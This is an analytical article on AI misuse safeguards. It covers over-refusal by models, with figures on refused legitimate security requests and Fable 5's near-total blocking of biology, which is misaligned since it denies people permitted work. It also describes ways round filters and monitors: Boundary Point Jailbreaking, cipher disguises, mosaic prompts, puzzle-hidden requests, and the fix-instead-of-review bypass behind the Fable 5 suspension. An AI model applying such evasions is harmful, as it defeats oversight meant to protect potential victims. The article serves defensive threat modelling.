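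Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory, so the assessment needs only the short instruction and a few tokens of output. A separate monitor would have to read the whole conversation again. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), by the Chinese technology writer AI寒武纪, puts the extra computation at less than 2%.

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. Self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of those that most needed review, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so they won't reveal kinds of harm that both miss. That is a realistic concern because, as AI寒武纪 explains, Claude learned to write the assessments from examples by a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview,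 and may have inherited its blind spots.

Still, self-assessment can detect harms that the training examples didn't cover. Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, then tested the model on the missing category. Detection hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. More capable models also do better. In an experiment with four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate, and the largest caught 96%.

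A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking. With ten thousand harmless conversations for every harmful one, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Anthropic's production filter in 2026 flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in total.

Anthropic groups the flags by customer every night, which makes them much more useful. Suppose reviewers look at any account with at least five flags in a day. An honest customer with 100 conversations a day would get about one flag on average and would reach five only about once in 300 days. Someone with ten harmful conversations in a day would reach five about 99% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent, which won't be true for every customer. A security company, for example, may use the same suspicious-looking vocabulary all day and collect dozens of false flags. For authorised security work, Anthropic can add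 a note to the instruction that names the permitted target, and Claude then flags only attacks on other targets.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. According to AI寒武纪, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate investment scams. These cases are strong evidence that the method adds to the existing filters, whatever its exact detection rate.

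AI寒武纪 expresses unease that users can't see any of this happening. Secrecy also helps make the method useful, because attackers who don't know they have been flagged can't use the flag to improve their next attempt.

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that if a jailbreak has just persuaded Claude to help, the model may remain persuaded when it assesses the conversation. A small external classifier understands less, but the jailbreak wasn't aimed at it. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't bypass through argument. A second layer adds less protection the more often it fails together with the first.

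### The arithmetic of layers and repeated attempts

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 10% of what gets past the first, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the second might miss 60% of what gets past the first, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. Each layer could miss 10% when tested alone in both cases, so separate tests can't show whether the combination misses 1% or 6%.

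Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *m*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

| How the two layers fail | Joint miss rate | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| The second misses 60% of what the first missed | 6% | 27% | 99.8% |

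Refusal training and filters lower the miss rate *m*, while account limits and bans lower the number of attempts *n*. At a 1% miss rate, limiting an attacker to 5 attempts instead of 100 reduces the chance that at least one gets through from 63% to 5%. If the attacker still had 100 attempts, the developer would have to cut the miss rate to about 0.05% to get the same result.

Bans can limit an attacker's attempts without a fixed quota. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure a 20% chance of getting the account closed, the attacker gets about five attempts on average and succeeds before the ban about 5% of the time. But an attacker with twenty accounts and five attempts on each gets 100 attempts and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Account limits therefore depend on identity checks that make new accounts hard to get.

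Anthropic's results suggest that overlapping failures are a problem. AI寒武纪 reports that when Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks in real time, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so about 68% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded still did. In ordinary traffic, self-assessment missed only 22% of what the stronger classifier flagged. At that miss rate, the attackers' success rate would have fallen to about 17%. The two tests used different data, and AI寒武纪 attributes the poor result to attackers seeing each block and rewording their requests. Even so, it would be unwise to estimate the chance of a successful jailbreak by multiplying the layers' miss rates on ordinary traffic.

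The calculation for repeated attempts also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. It therefore overestimates the overall chance of success for an attacker who keeps sending nearly identical prompts and underestimates it for one who learns from each failure. The formula also treats one success as enough. That may be true for a single exploit, but a project with ten difficult steps requires ten successes, or one jailbreak that keeps working.

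A limit of five attempts works only if the developer enforces it in time. Anthropic groups its self-assessment flags at night, but an attacker could make all 100 attempts in an afternoon. The developer therefore needs a faster check, such as a running count of blocked requests on each account, to stop the sixth attempt.

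## How does each one fail, and when can the other compensate?

Threat models and filters can each be too strict or too lenient. Developers hear when a system is too strict, because customers complain that they can't get help with harmless work. They rarely hear when it is too lenient, because an attacker who gets a useful answer has no reason to report it. Running a filter is therefore a much better way to find where a threat model is too strict than where it is too lenient.

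### Errors in the threat model

The worst error in threat modelling is to leave out a harm entirely, because the filter won't screen for it either and its logs will look normal. The developer will probably learn of the problem from a victim, the police, or a monitor with a broader task, such as Claude's self-assessment.

Developers can also overlook the harm that a safeguard does. The formula for the blocking threshold includes *F*, the loss from blocking a harmless request. A developer who pictures a student having to rephrase a question will set *F* low, but the loss can be very large for a security team responding to a break-in. Those users will report the problem.

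Underestimating the attacker is harder to notice, because the same description of the attacker shapes the filter's training examples and the red team's instructions. For Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic considered governments as well as amateurs. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and it warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A threat model can also underestimate an attacker's scale. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes distillation, or copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers, as an industrial operation that often uses thousands of fake accounts. Limits designed for an attacker with five accounts will barely slow such an operation.

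A third error is to use an outdated baseline for what other models can do. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that attackers don't need jailbreaks. They can choose open-weight models with far fewer restrictions, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which Bianco thinks have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If those models can do a particular task, a filter that blocks it inconveniences defenders and protects few victims. The filter's logs can't show whether they can, because they only record what people asked for. The developer has to keep testing the alternatives, task by task, and even then people may disagree about the result, as they did over Fable 5.

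A filter is most useful for exposing rules that are too vague. "Block dangerous biology" is hard to apply when labelling training examples, because legitimate research can involve dangerous material. Scientists who make live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Labellers will disagree about such examples, or the classifier will treat similar requests differently, and the developer will have to write a more precise rule.

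### Do jailbreaks make models less capable?

Some safety arguments have relied on the assumption that jailbreaks make models less capable. The idea is that an attacker has to disguise a request so heavily to get it past the filter that the model struggles to answer it well.

This was a reasonable belief in 2025. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, so that the researchers could jailbreak them and check the answers. The jailbroken models consistently did worse, with losses ranging from almost nothing to over 90% depending on the attack. In Anthropic's January 2026 tests, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried two disguises, which cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a science test from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

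Four months later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested the assumption more thoroughly. The researchers, who also work at Anthropic, collected 28 jailbreaks from bounty hunters, expert red teams and academic papers. They applied them to five Claude models, and tested the strongest, Opus 4.6, both normally and with its maximum amount of thinking. Since they couldn't safely grade weapons instructions, they used five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. They tried each jailbreak with ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They defined the loss as

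loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

The table shows the results for GPQA Diamond, the same science test that Anthropic used in January.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with a jailbreak | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
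| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

Across all five tests, the average loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Most of the remaining loss came from one test about planning DNA cloning, where accuracy dropped from 97.0% to 73.2%. The loss on the other four tests averaged about 3.5%. Stronger models lose less partly because they are better at undoing disguises. For example, Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

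An attacker cares how good the answers are, not how much the jailbreak degraded them. By that standard the results are worse for defenders than the percentages suggest, because a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on every test.

These averages include many jailbreaks that Anthropic's filters would stop. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ran the jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology prompts against the filter then in use. Some elaborate ciphers got past it between 52% and 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, roughly in line with the old assumption. The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Xander Davies and colleagues published in 2026. It got past the filter 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%, or about 2% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. The assumption therefore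 fails for the attack that matters most, because a serious attacker will look for the best one available.

The assumption may still hold for longer projects. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 trained not to refuse worked through 30 open-ended biology tasks using tools. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. The researchers give this result little weight because adapting a jailbreak to an agent takes skill, and a real attacker might do it better. The agents also repeatedly stopped using the ciphers partway through, which a monitor would probably have detected.

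A threat model should now assume that a jailbroken model is as capable as one without safeguards, unless the developer has tested that particular combination of model, jailbreak and kind of task. All the evidence comes from harmless questions put to one family of models, but the trend is clear enough that a developer who claims a jailbreak makes a model less capable should have to prove it.

The change can greatly alter a safeguard requirement. In the earlier example of forty novices, the unguarded model gave an uplift of 30 percentage points. A developer who expected jailbreaks to halve that would plan for 15 points. If the true loss is 2%, the uplift is about 29 points, and the filter has to let through roughly half as many attackers to keep the expected harm the same. The developer could not detect this mistake from the filter's records alone, because they show whether an answer got through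 but not whether it was any good.

### Missed disguises and attackers who adapt

A filter can't limit the damage from a disguised request it misses, so the developer has to do that in advance, for example by choosing a broad rule. When Fable 5's filter blocked almost all biology, attackers had to hide that they were asking about biology, rather than only why they were asking, as they would under a narrower rule.

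Developers can also keep the most dangerous abilities out of the public model. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so a disguised request that gets past Fable's filter can unlock abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted users. If a developer trains some of those abilities into a separate model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, a disguised request can unlock fewer of them in the public model.

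Filters also get weaker as attackers learn how they behave. Optimising an attack to evade a filter doesn't necessarily make it more confusing to the model. Zhu and colleagues checked 135 variants from one run of Boundary Point Jailbreaking and found that the variants that best evaded the classifier degraded the model's answers no more than the others did.

An automated search learns by trying many prompts, so a developer that has already decided to count blocked requests, limit new accounts and check identities can make the search slow and expensive. The developer can also retrain the filter once it finds the attack, but the retrained filter may wrongly block honest users. In June 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined Fable 5's classifiers to respond to new threats. Developers should expect these false positives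 and decide beforehand which users can least tolerate them.

### Harm that no single conversation contains

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "mosaic prompt" for an attack that splits a harmful project into harmless pieces, as in the earlier example of ten questions from ten accounts.

How much this matters depends on the attacker in the threat model. The attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. A novice usually doesn't know this, while an expert does but gains less from the pieces. The main danger is an attacker whose knowledge is somewhere in between, or a model that also reveals the overall plan.

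The developer has to decide how long to keep data and who may examine it. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer carries out any human review by default. This is sensible if one employee of an honest company is misusing the model. But if the company itself is the attacker, the reviewer works for the attacker, and Anthropic has to rely on its automated checks and on having vetted the customer properly.

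### What a single flag is worth

Even a very accurate filter will mostly flag harmless exchanges if attacks are rare enough. Suppose 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it would flag about 500 harmless ones and 9 or 10 harmful ones.

| | Exchanges | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9.5 |
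| Harmless | 999,990 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 510 |

Only 9.5 of the 510 flags, or 1.9%, are correct. The false-positive rate in this example is realistic, because Anthropic's production system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in total. The number of harmful exchanges is a guess, and if it were 100 in a million, about 16% of the flags would be correct.

Catching more attackers barely raises the share of flags that are correct. Even if the filter caught all ten, only 2% of its flags would be correct. To raise that to half, its false-positive rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to roughly one in 100,000.

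Blocking all 510 exchanges is still worthwhile if missing a harmful one is at least 53 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That is easy to believe for biological weapons, particularly if honest users get an answer from an older model instead.

Automatic bans are much harder to justify. If the 510 exchanges came from different accounts, banning every flagged account would shut out 500 honest customers to remove nine or ten attackers. Losing an account can interrupt someone's work for weeks, while a blocked message may delay them by a minute.

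Human review helps, but it is slow and leaves many wrongful bans. At five minutes each, reading 510 exchanges takes more than 42 hours, or about four and a half hours for every real attacker found. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful exchanges and misjudge 2% of the harmless ones. They would then confirm the flags on between eight and nine attackers and ten innocent people, so more than half of the resulting bans would be mistakes. A developer should therefore base bans on several flags or other evidence about the account, unless a single exchange is unmistakably harmful.

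According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so the figures don't measure how well its jailbreak filters work.

Between 1,700 and about 47,000 bans were probably wrong, assuming that Anthropic judged the appeals correctly. The lower number counts only successful appeals, and fewer than 4% of banned users appealed. About 3.3% of appeals succeeded, and the higher number assumes that the same share of all bans were wrong. That is probably too high, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

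### The burden on legitimate users

False positives don't fall evenly across users. They fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles an attack, above all security professionals and biologists.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models from 2024 refused legitimate security requests. It used 2,390 real prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. They refused 43.8% of requests for help securing a system and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none about reading logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

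Saying that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests with such a statement and 11.6% of those without one. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when a task looked suspicious, so the researchers removed the statements and tried again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall may be chance, because they reworded prompts that a model had already refused, so the rate could only go down.

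The study tested refusal training in old models and counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so its percentages don't describe the filters of 2026. Models still can't verify a claim of authorisation, though. Such a claim should therefore make little difference, but in the study it seems to have counted against honest users.

The best-known complaint came from Hugging Face after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

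The intruders had fewer restrictions than the people investigating them. According to SANS, a security training organisation, OpenAI was testing the models with reduced refusals of cyber requests. SANS also expects security chiefs to recognise the problem with refusals immediately.

Other professionals have had similar trouble. One told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of attack code. Bianco advises security teams to track how often models refuse their requests and to have a fallback ready, or to use a model that won't refuse. Hugging Face also recommends preparing a self-hosted model before an emergency, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

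Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders can't tell which safeguard blocked the requests or whether a vetted account would have avoided the problem. Access tiers are the obvious remedy, but they only help teams that apply early, because even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest cyber tier is too slow for a company already under attack.

Anthropic has also narrowed its rules. In the coding tool Claude Code, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's did. Part of the improvement comes from a better threat model rather than a better classifier, since Anthropic no longer aims to block searches for flaws in source code.

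Its changes in biology were larger. To avoid delaying the whole model by weeks or months, Anthropic had released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that the excessive blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic replaced the filter. Its staff had taken advice from experts inside and outside the company, rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help doctors more. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. In September, Anthropic announced a separate programme to give vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1, starting with a small group of US organisations. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now invites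 researchers to apply.

Anthropic said in August that its update that month reduced all biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, but in September it applied that figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. It also says it verified that the new filter would "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it hasn't published how often the filter fails to. The update was probably worthwhile, because when nearly all flags are false, a developer can remove most of them without releasing many harmful answers. Users can notice the drop in false positives, but they can't tell whether the filter now misses more harmful requests.

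### Why no filter can be perfect

Two groups of computer scientists have proved that filters have limits that no engineering can remove, but both proofs depend on assumptions that matter a great deal in practice.

Glukhov and colleagues consider a filter that reads only the model's output. They assume the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, the user can decode the result, and the filter doesn't know which code the user is using. They also require the filter to treat encoded harmful text as harmful if its reader can decode it.

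Suppose a filter must forbid any text that a user could decode into forbidden text. If it forbids instructions for a weapon, it must also forbid a cake recipe, because some reversible code turns the instructions into exactly that recipe. The same reasoning applies to any other text, so the filter must permit either every text up to a given length or none.

In an extreme version, a model that may give only two different replies could still leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 exchanges. An output filter can't prevent this in principle, but a limit on requests per account would make it too slow to be practical. Glukhov and colleagues recommend this kind of remedy, urging developers to treat filtering as a security problem and to add access controls and user monitoring.

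They also draw on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is harmful. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but antivirus companies struggle with a practical version of the same problem.

The proof about outputs doesn't cover filters that also read the prompt, where the user may have described the code, or filters that read the model's activations. It therefore doesn't apply to Anthropic's exchange classifiers or probes, although mosaic prompts remain a problem for both.

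Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different limit using cryptography. Their main result concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect and can't inspect its internals. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a fixed amount of time to solve, even with many computers working at once. In one well-known kind, the solver has to calculate

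*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*

Here *n* is the product of two large primes, and "mod *n*" means taking the remainder after dividing by *n*. Without knowing the primes, the solver must start with *r* and square it *t* times, one after another. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. If *t* is a billion and *n* is 2,048 bits long, the shortcut needs a few thousand multiplications instead of a billion.

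In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request using the solution to a puzzle as the key, then hides the encrypted request in the apparently random word choices of an innocent prompt. A model with time to solve the puzzle can recover the request, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues prove that a model with this weakness can exist, but not that every model has it. They design a model to find the hidden message, solve the puzzle and obey, and they acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived. In two further results, the model and attacker cooperate, using a cryptographic key to defeat even filters with much more computing power.

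Another of their results applies to output filters, including some more powerful than the model. It covers cases in which the harm is very hard to recognise, such as a business plan with a damaging consequence buried in it. It doesn't apply when an answer is easy to recognise as harmful, as explicit weapons instructions often are.

They conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters outside the model, which is right if safety means a guarantee against every possible model and prompt. Their conclusion also gives developers a good reason to use probes, which read the activations of a model that may already have decoded a disguised prompt. But a filter can be useful without offering a guarantee. The proofs show that some attack will succeed, while threat modelling involves estimating how many people could find it and what it would cost them. A filter can meet a requirement to stop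 a novice with less than $30,000 even though a team of cryptographers could get past it.

### Failures that get past both

The two methods can't correct each other when both rely on the same mistake. A developer uses the threat model to write the filter's rules, generate its training data and choose the red team's questions. If the threat model omits a route to a weapon, the filter never learns to recognise it and the red team never tries it, so the filter passes its test. More layers built from the same threat model would probably fail in the same place, so the developer needs outsiders who start from their own list of harms.

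Harm can still occur when both methods work as intended. A vetted security tester may get permitted help and use it against a company that never agreed to the test. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes research in which harmless answers from a guarded model made an unguarded open-weight model better at dangerous tasks.

Attackers can also switch to someone else's model. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, points out that developers can't repair copies of an open-weight model after release, so a known jailbreak of such a model can keep working indefinitely. When attackers switch models, even a company with an excellent threat model and filter can only help the likely victims prepare.

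## What did the suspension of Claude Fable 5 show about the two together?

In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it, because researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic and the government largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it was dangerous, and the filter's records weren't enough to resolve the disagreement.

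### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government hadn't objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved the release after working with the company to test the model.

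On Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past the model's safeguards. It is unclear whether the government had asked for the tests, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. In the calls that followed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow.

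At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its filters couldn't enforce the order because a prompt doesn't reveal the sender's nationality, so any check had to happen at the account level.

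Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the order on a 2018 law. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use the models remotely and never receive a copy.

On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Fortune, 2026; Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters). In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributes the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the chance that they would reach the wrong users. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

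Ten days before the suspension, an executive order had set up a voluntary framework under which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials claimed that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent cyber executive order. The complaint is odd because the framework is voluntary, particularly if the government had already tested the model. As Thomas and colleagues describe it, the framework also concerns access before release, whereas this dispute was about a jailbreak that became known after release. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, argues that the government needs a standing process for such cases.

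Other developers soon felt the effects. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* notes that OpenAI didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

### What got past the filter

The most detailed outside description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

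Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review this code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the fixes.

Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. But the filter was at least inconsistent. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so Fable's response to the request for a fix included much of what it had withheld from the other request.

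Anthropic's rules for the filter don't clearly settle the matter either. Most of what Fable did falls into the benign or low-risk categories, but in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic calls the finding a borderline case that reached only into the safety margin. Yet its list of high-risk uses includes developing exploits, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. Under a literal reading of that list, the filter should have blocked the code but didn't.

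Moussouris's description suggests why it might have done so. A script that tests a fix often has to attempt the attack that the fix should stop, so a defender can use the same few lines to check the fix that an attacker could use to start developing an exploit.

### Why the two sides judged it differently

Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers no uplift. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, the company said that other public models could find, without any jailbreak, the flaws it had seen. If so, getting past Fable's filter gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

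The government's argument began with the strength of the model behind the filter. Nolan reports that an administration official told Axios that other models on the market posed less of a risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. David Sacks, a White House adviser, described Fable's guardrails as the barrier between a consumer product and the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that Amodei had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He also argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic's own past warnings supported this argument, since it had held back an earlier Mythos model for fear of misuse.

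The government also had a particular attacker in mind. Lutnick warned Amodei in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

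Anthropic's tests measured only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, so they can't rule out the government's fear that a more dangerous user might obtain something worse by the same method. If weaker models can find the flaws in Amazon's report, those flaws were easy to find, but the technique might still work on flaws that only Mythos can find. Testing it on such flaws would have done much to settle the dispute. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in the report.

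The government's case has a larger gap, because the government has not publicly shown the technique producing anything dangerous. Anthropic said on June 12 that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It was reasonable to ask how far the technique could go, but the public has not seen an answer good enough to justify cutting off a product that, by Anthropic's count, had hundreds of millions of users.

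Security experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The letter had nearly 150 signatures within days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). It described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media.

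The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moussouris, who also signed, notes that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report. The letter also conflicts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model. If the signatories are right, Fable never needed such a strict filter. On June 26, CNAS still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested. A week later, Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) noted that cybersecurity experts had disputed Amazon's alarm.

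### The repair and its price

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the order, tested the original and updated safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong".

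The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new one. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported. Anthropic didn't say how many more.

Anthropic made the filter stricter, which was a poor trade on its own view of the danger. If every other model gives the same answer, a miss does little damage. Suppose a miss is a tenth as bad as a false alarm. The earlier formula then puts the blocking threshold at 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, so the filter should let nearly all such requests through.

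The decision makes more sense if a missed jailbreak might expose some of Mythos's capabilities, as the government feared. Anthropic could also have defended the decision as a precaution, since attackers might have built on a widely known technique. Anthropic also needed the government's agreement to restore its product.

Moussouris correctly predicted that any repair would make the model worse for defenders, though she was wrong to say that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed, at least if blocking it counts as a fix. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She also expects other US developers to make their filters oversensitive so that the government doesn't single them out.

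The classifier affected writers too. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that when its author asked Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks, the classifier passed the conversation to Opus 4.8.

In September, Anthropic stopped blocking searches for flaws in source code, so Fable 5.1 was allowed to do much of what had led to Fable 5's suspension three months earlier.

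### A severity scale for jailbreaks

During the suspension, the White House and Anthropic began working on a way to assess such flaws and guide any government response, according to Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026). After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Graders use it to score a jailbreak on four factors.

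| Factor | What graders ask | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target, task or attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
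| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

When scoring capability gain, graders consider the attacker's knowledge of hacking, so a jailbreak scores lower if only an expert could sort the good exploits it produces from the bad ones. When scoring ease of weaponization, they consider the attacker's skill with language models. A jailbreak could therefore be very hard to use and still give a professional hacker a lot of help.

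Graders add the four scores to get a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, graders can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough, if the developer can't fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak is much worse when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

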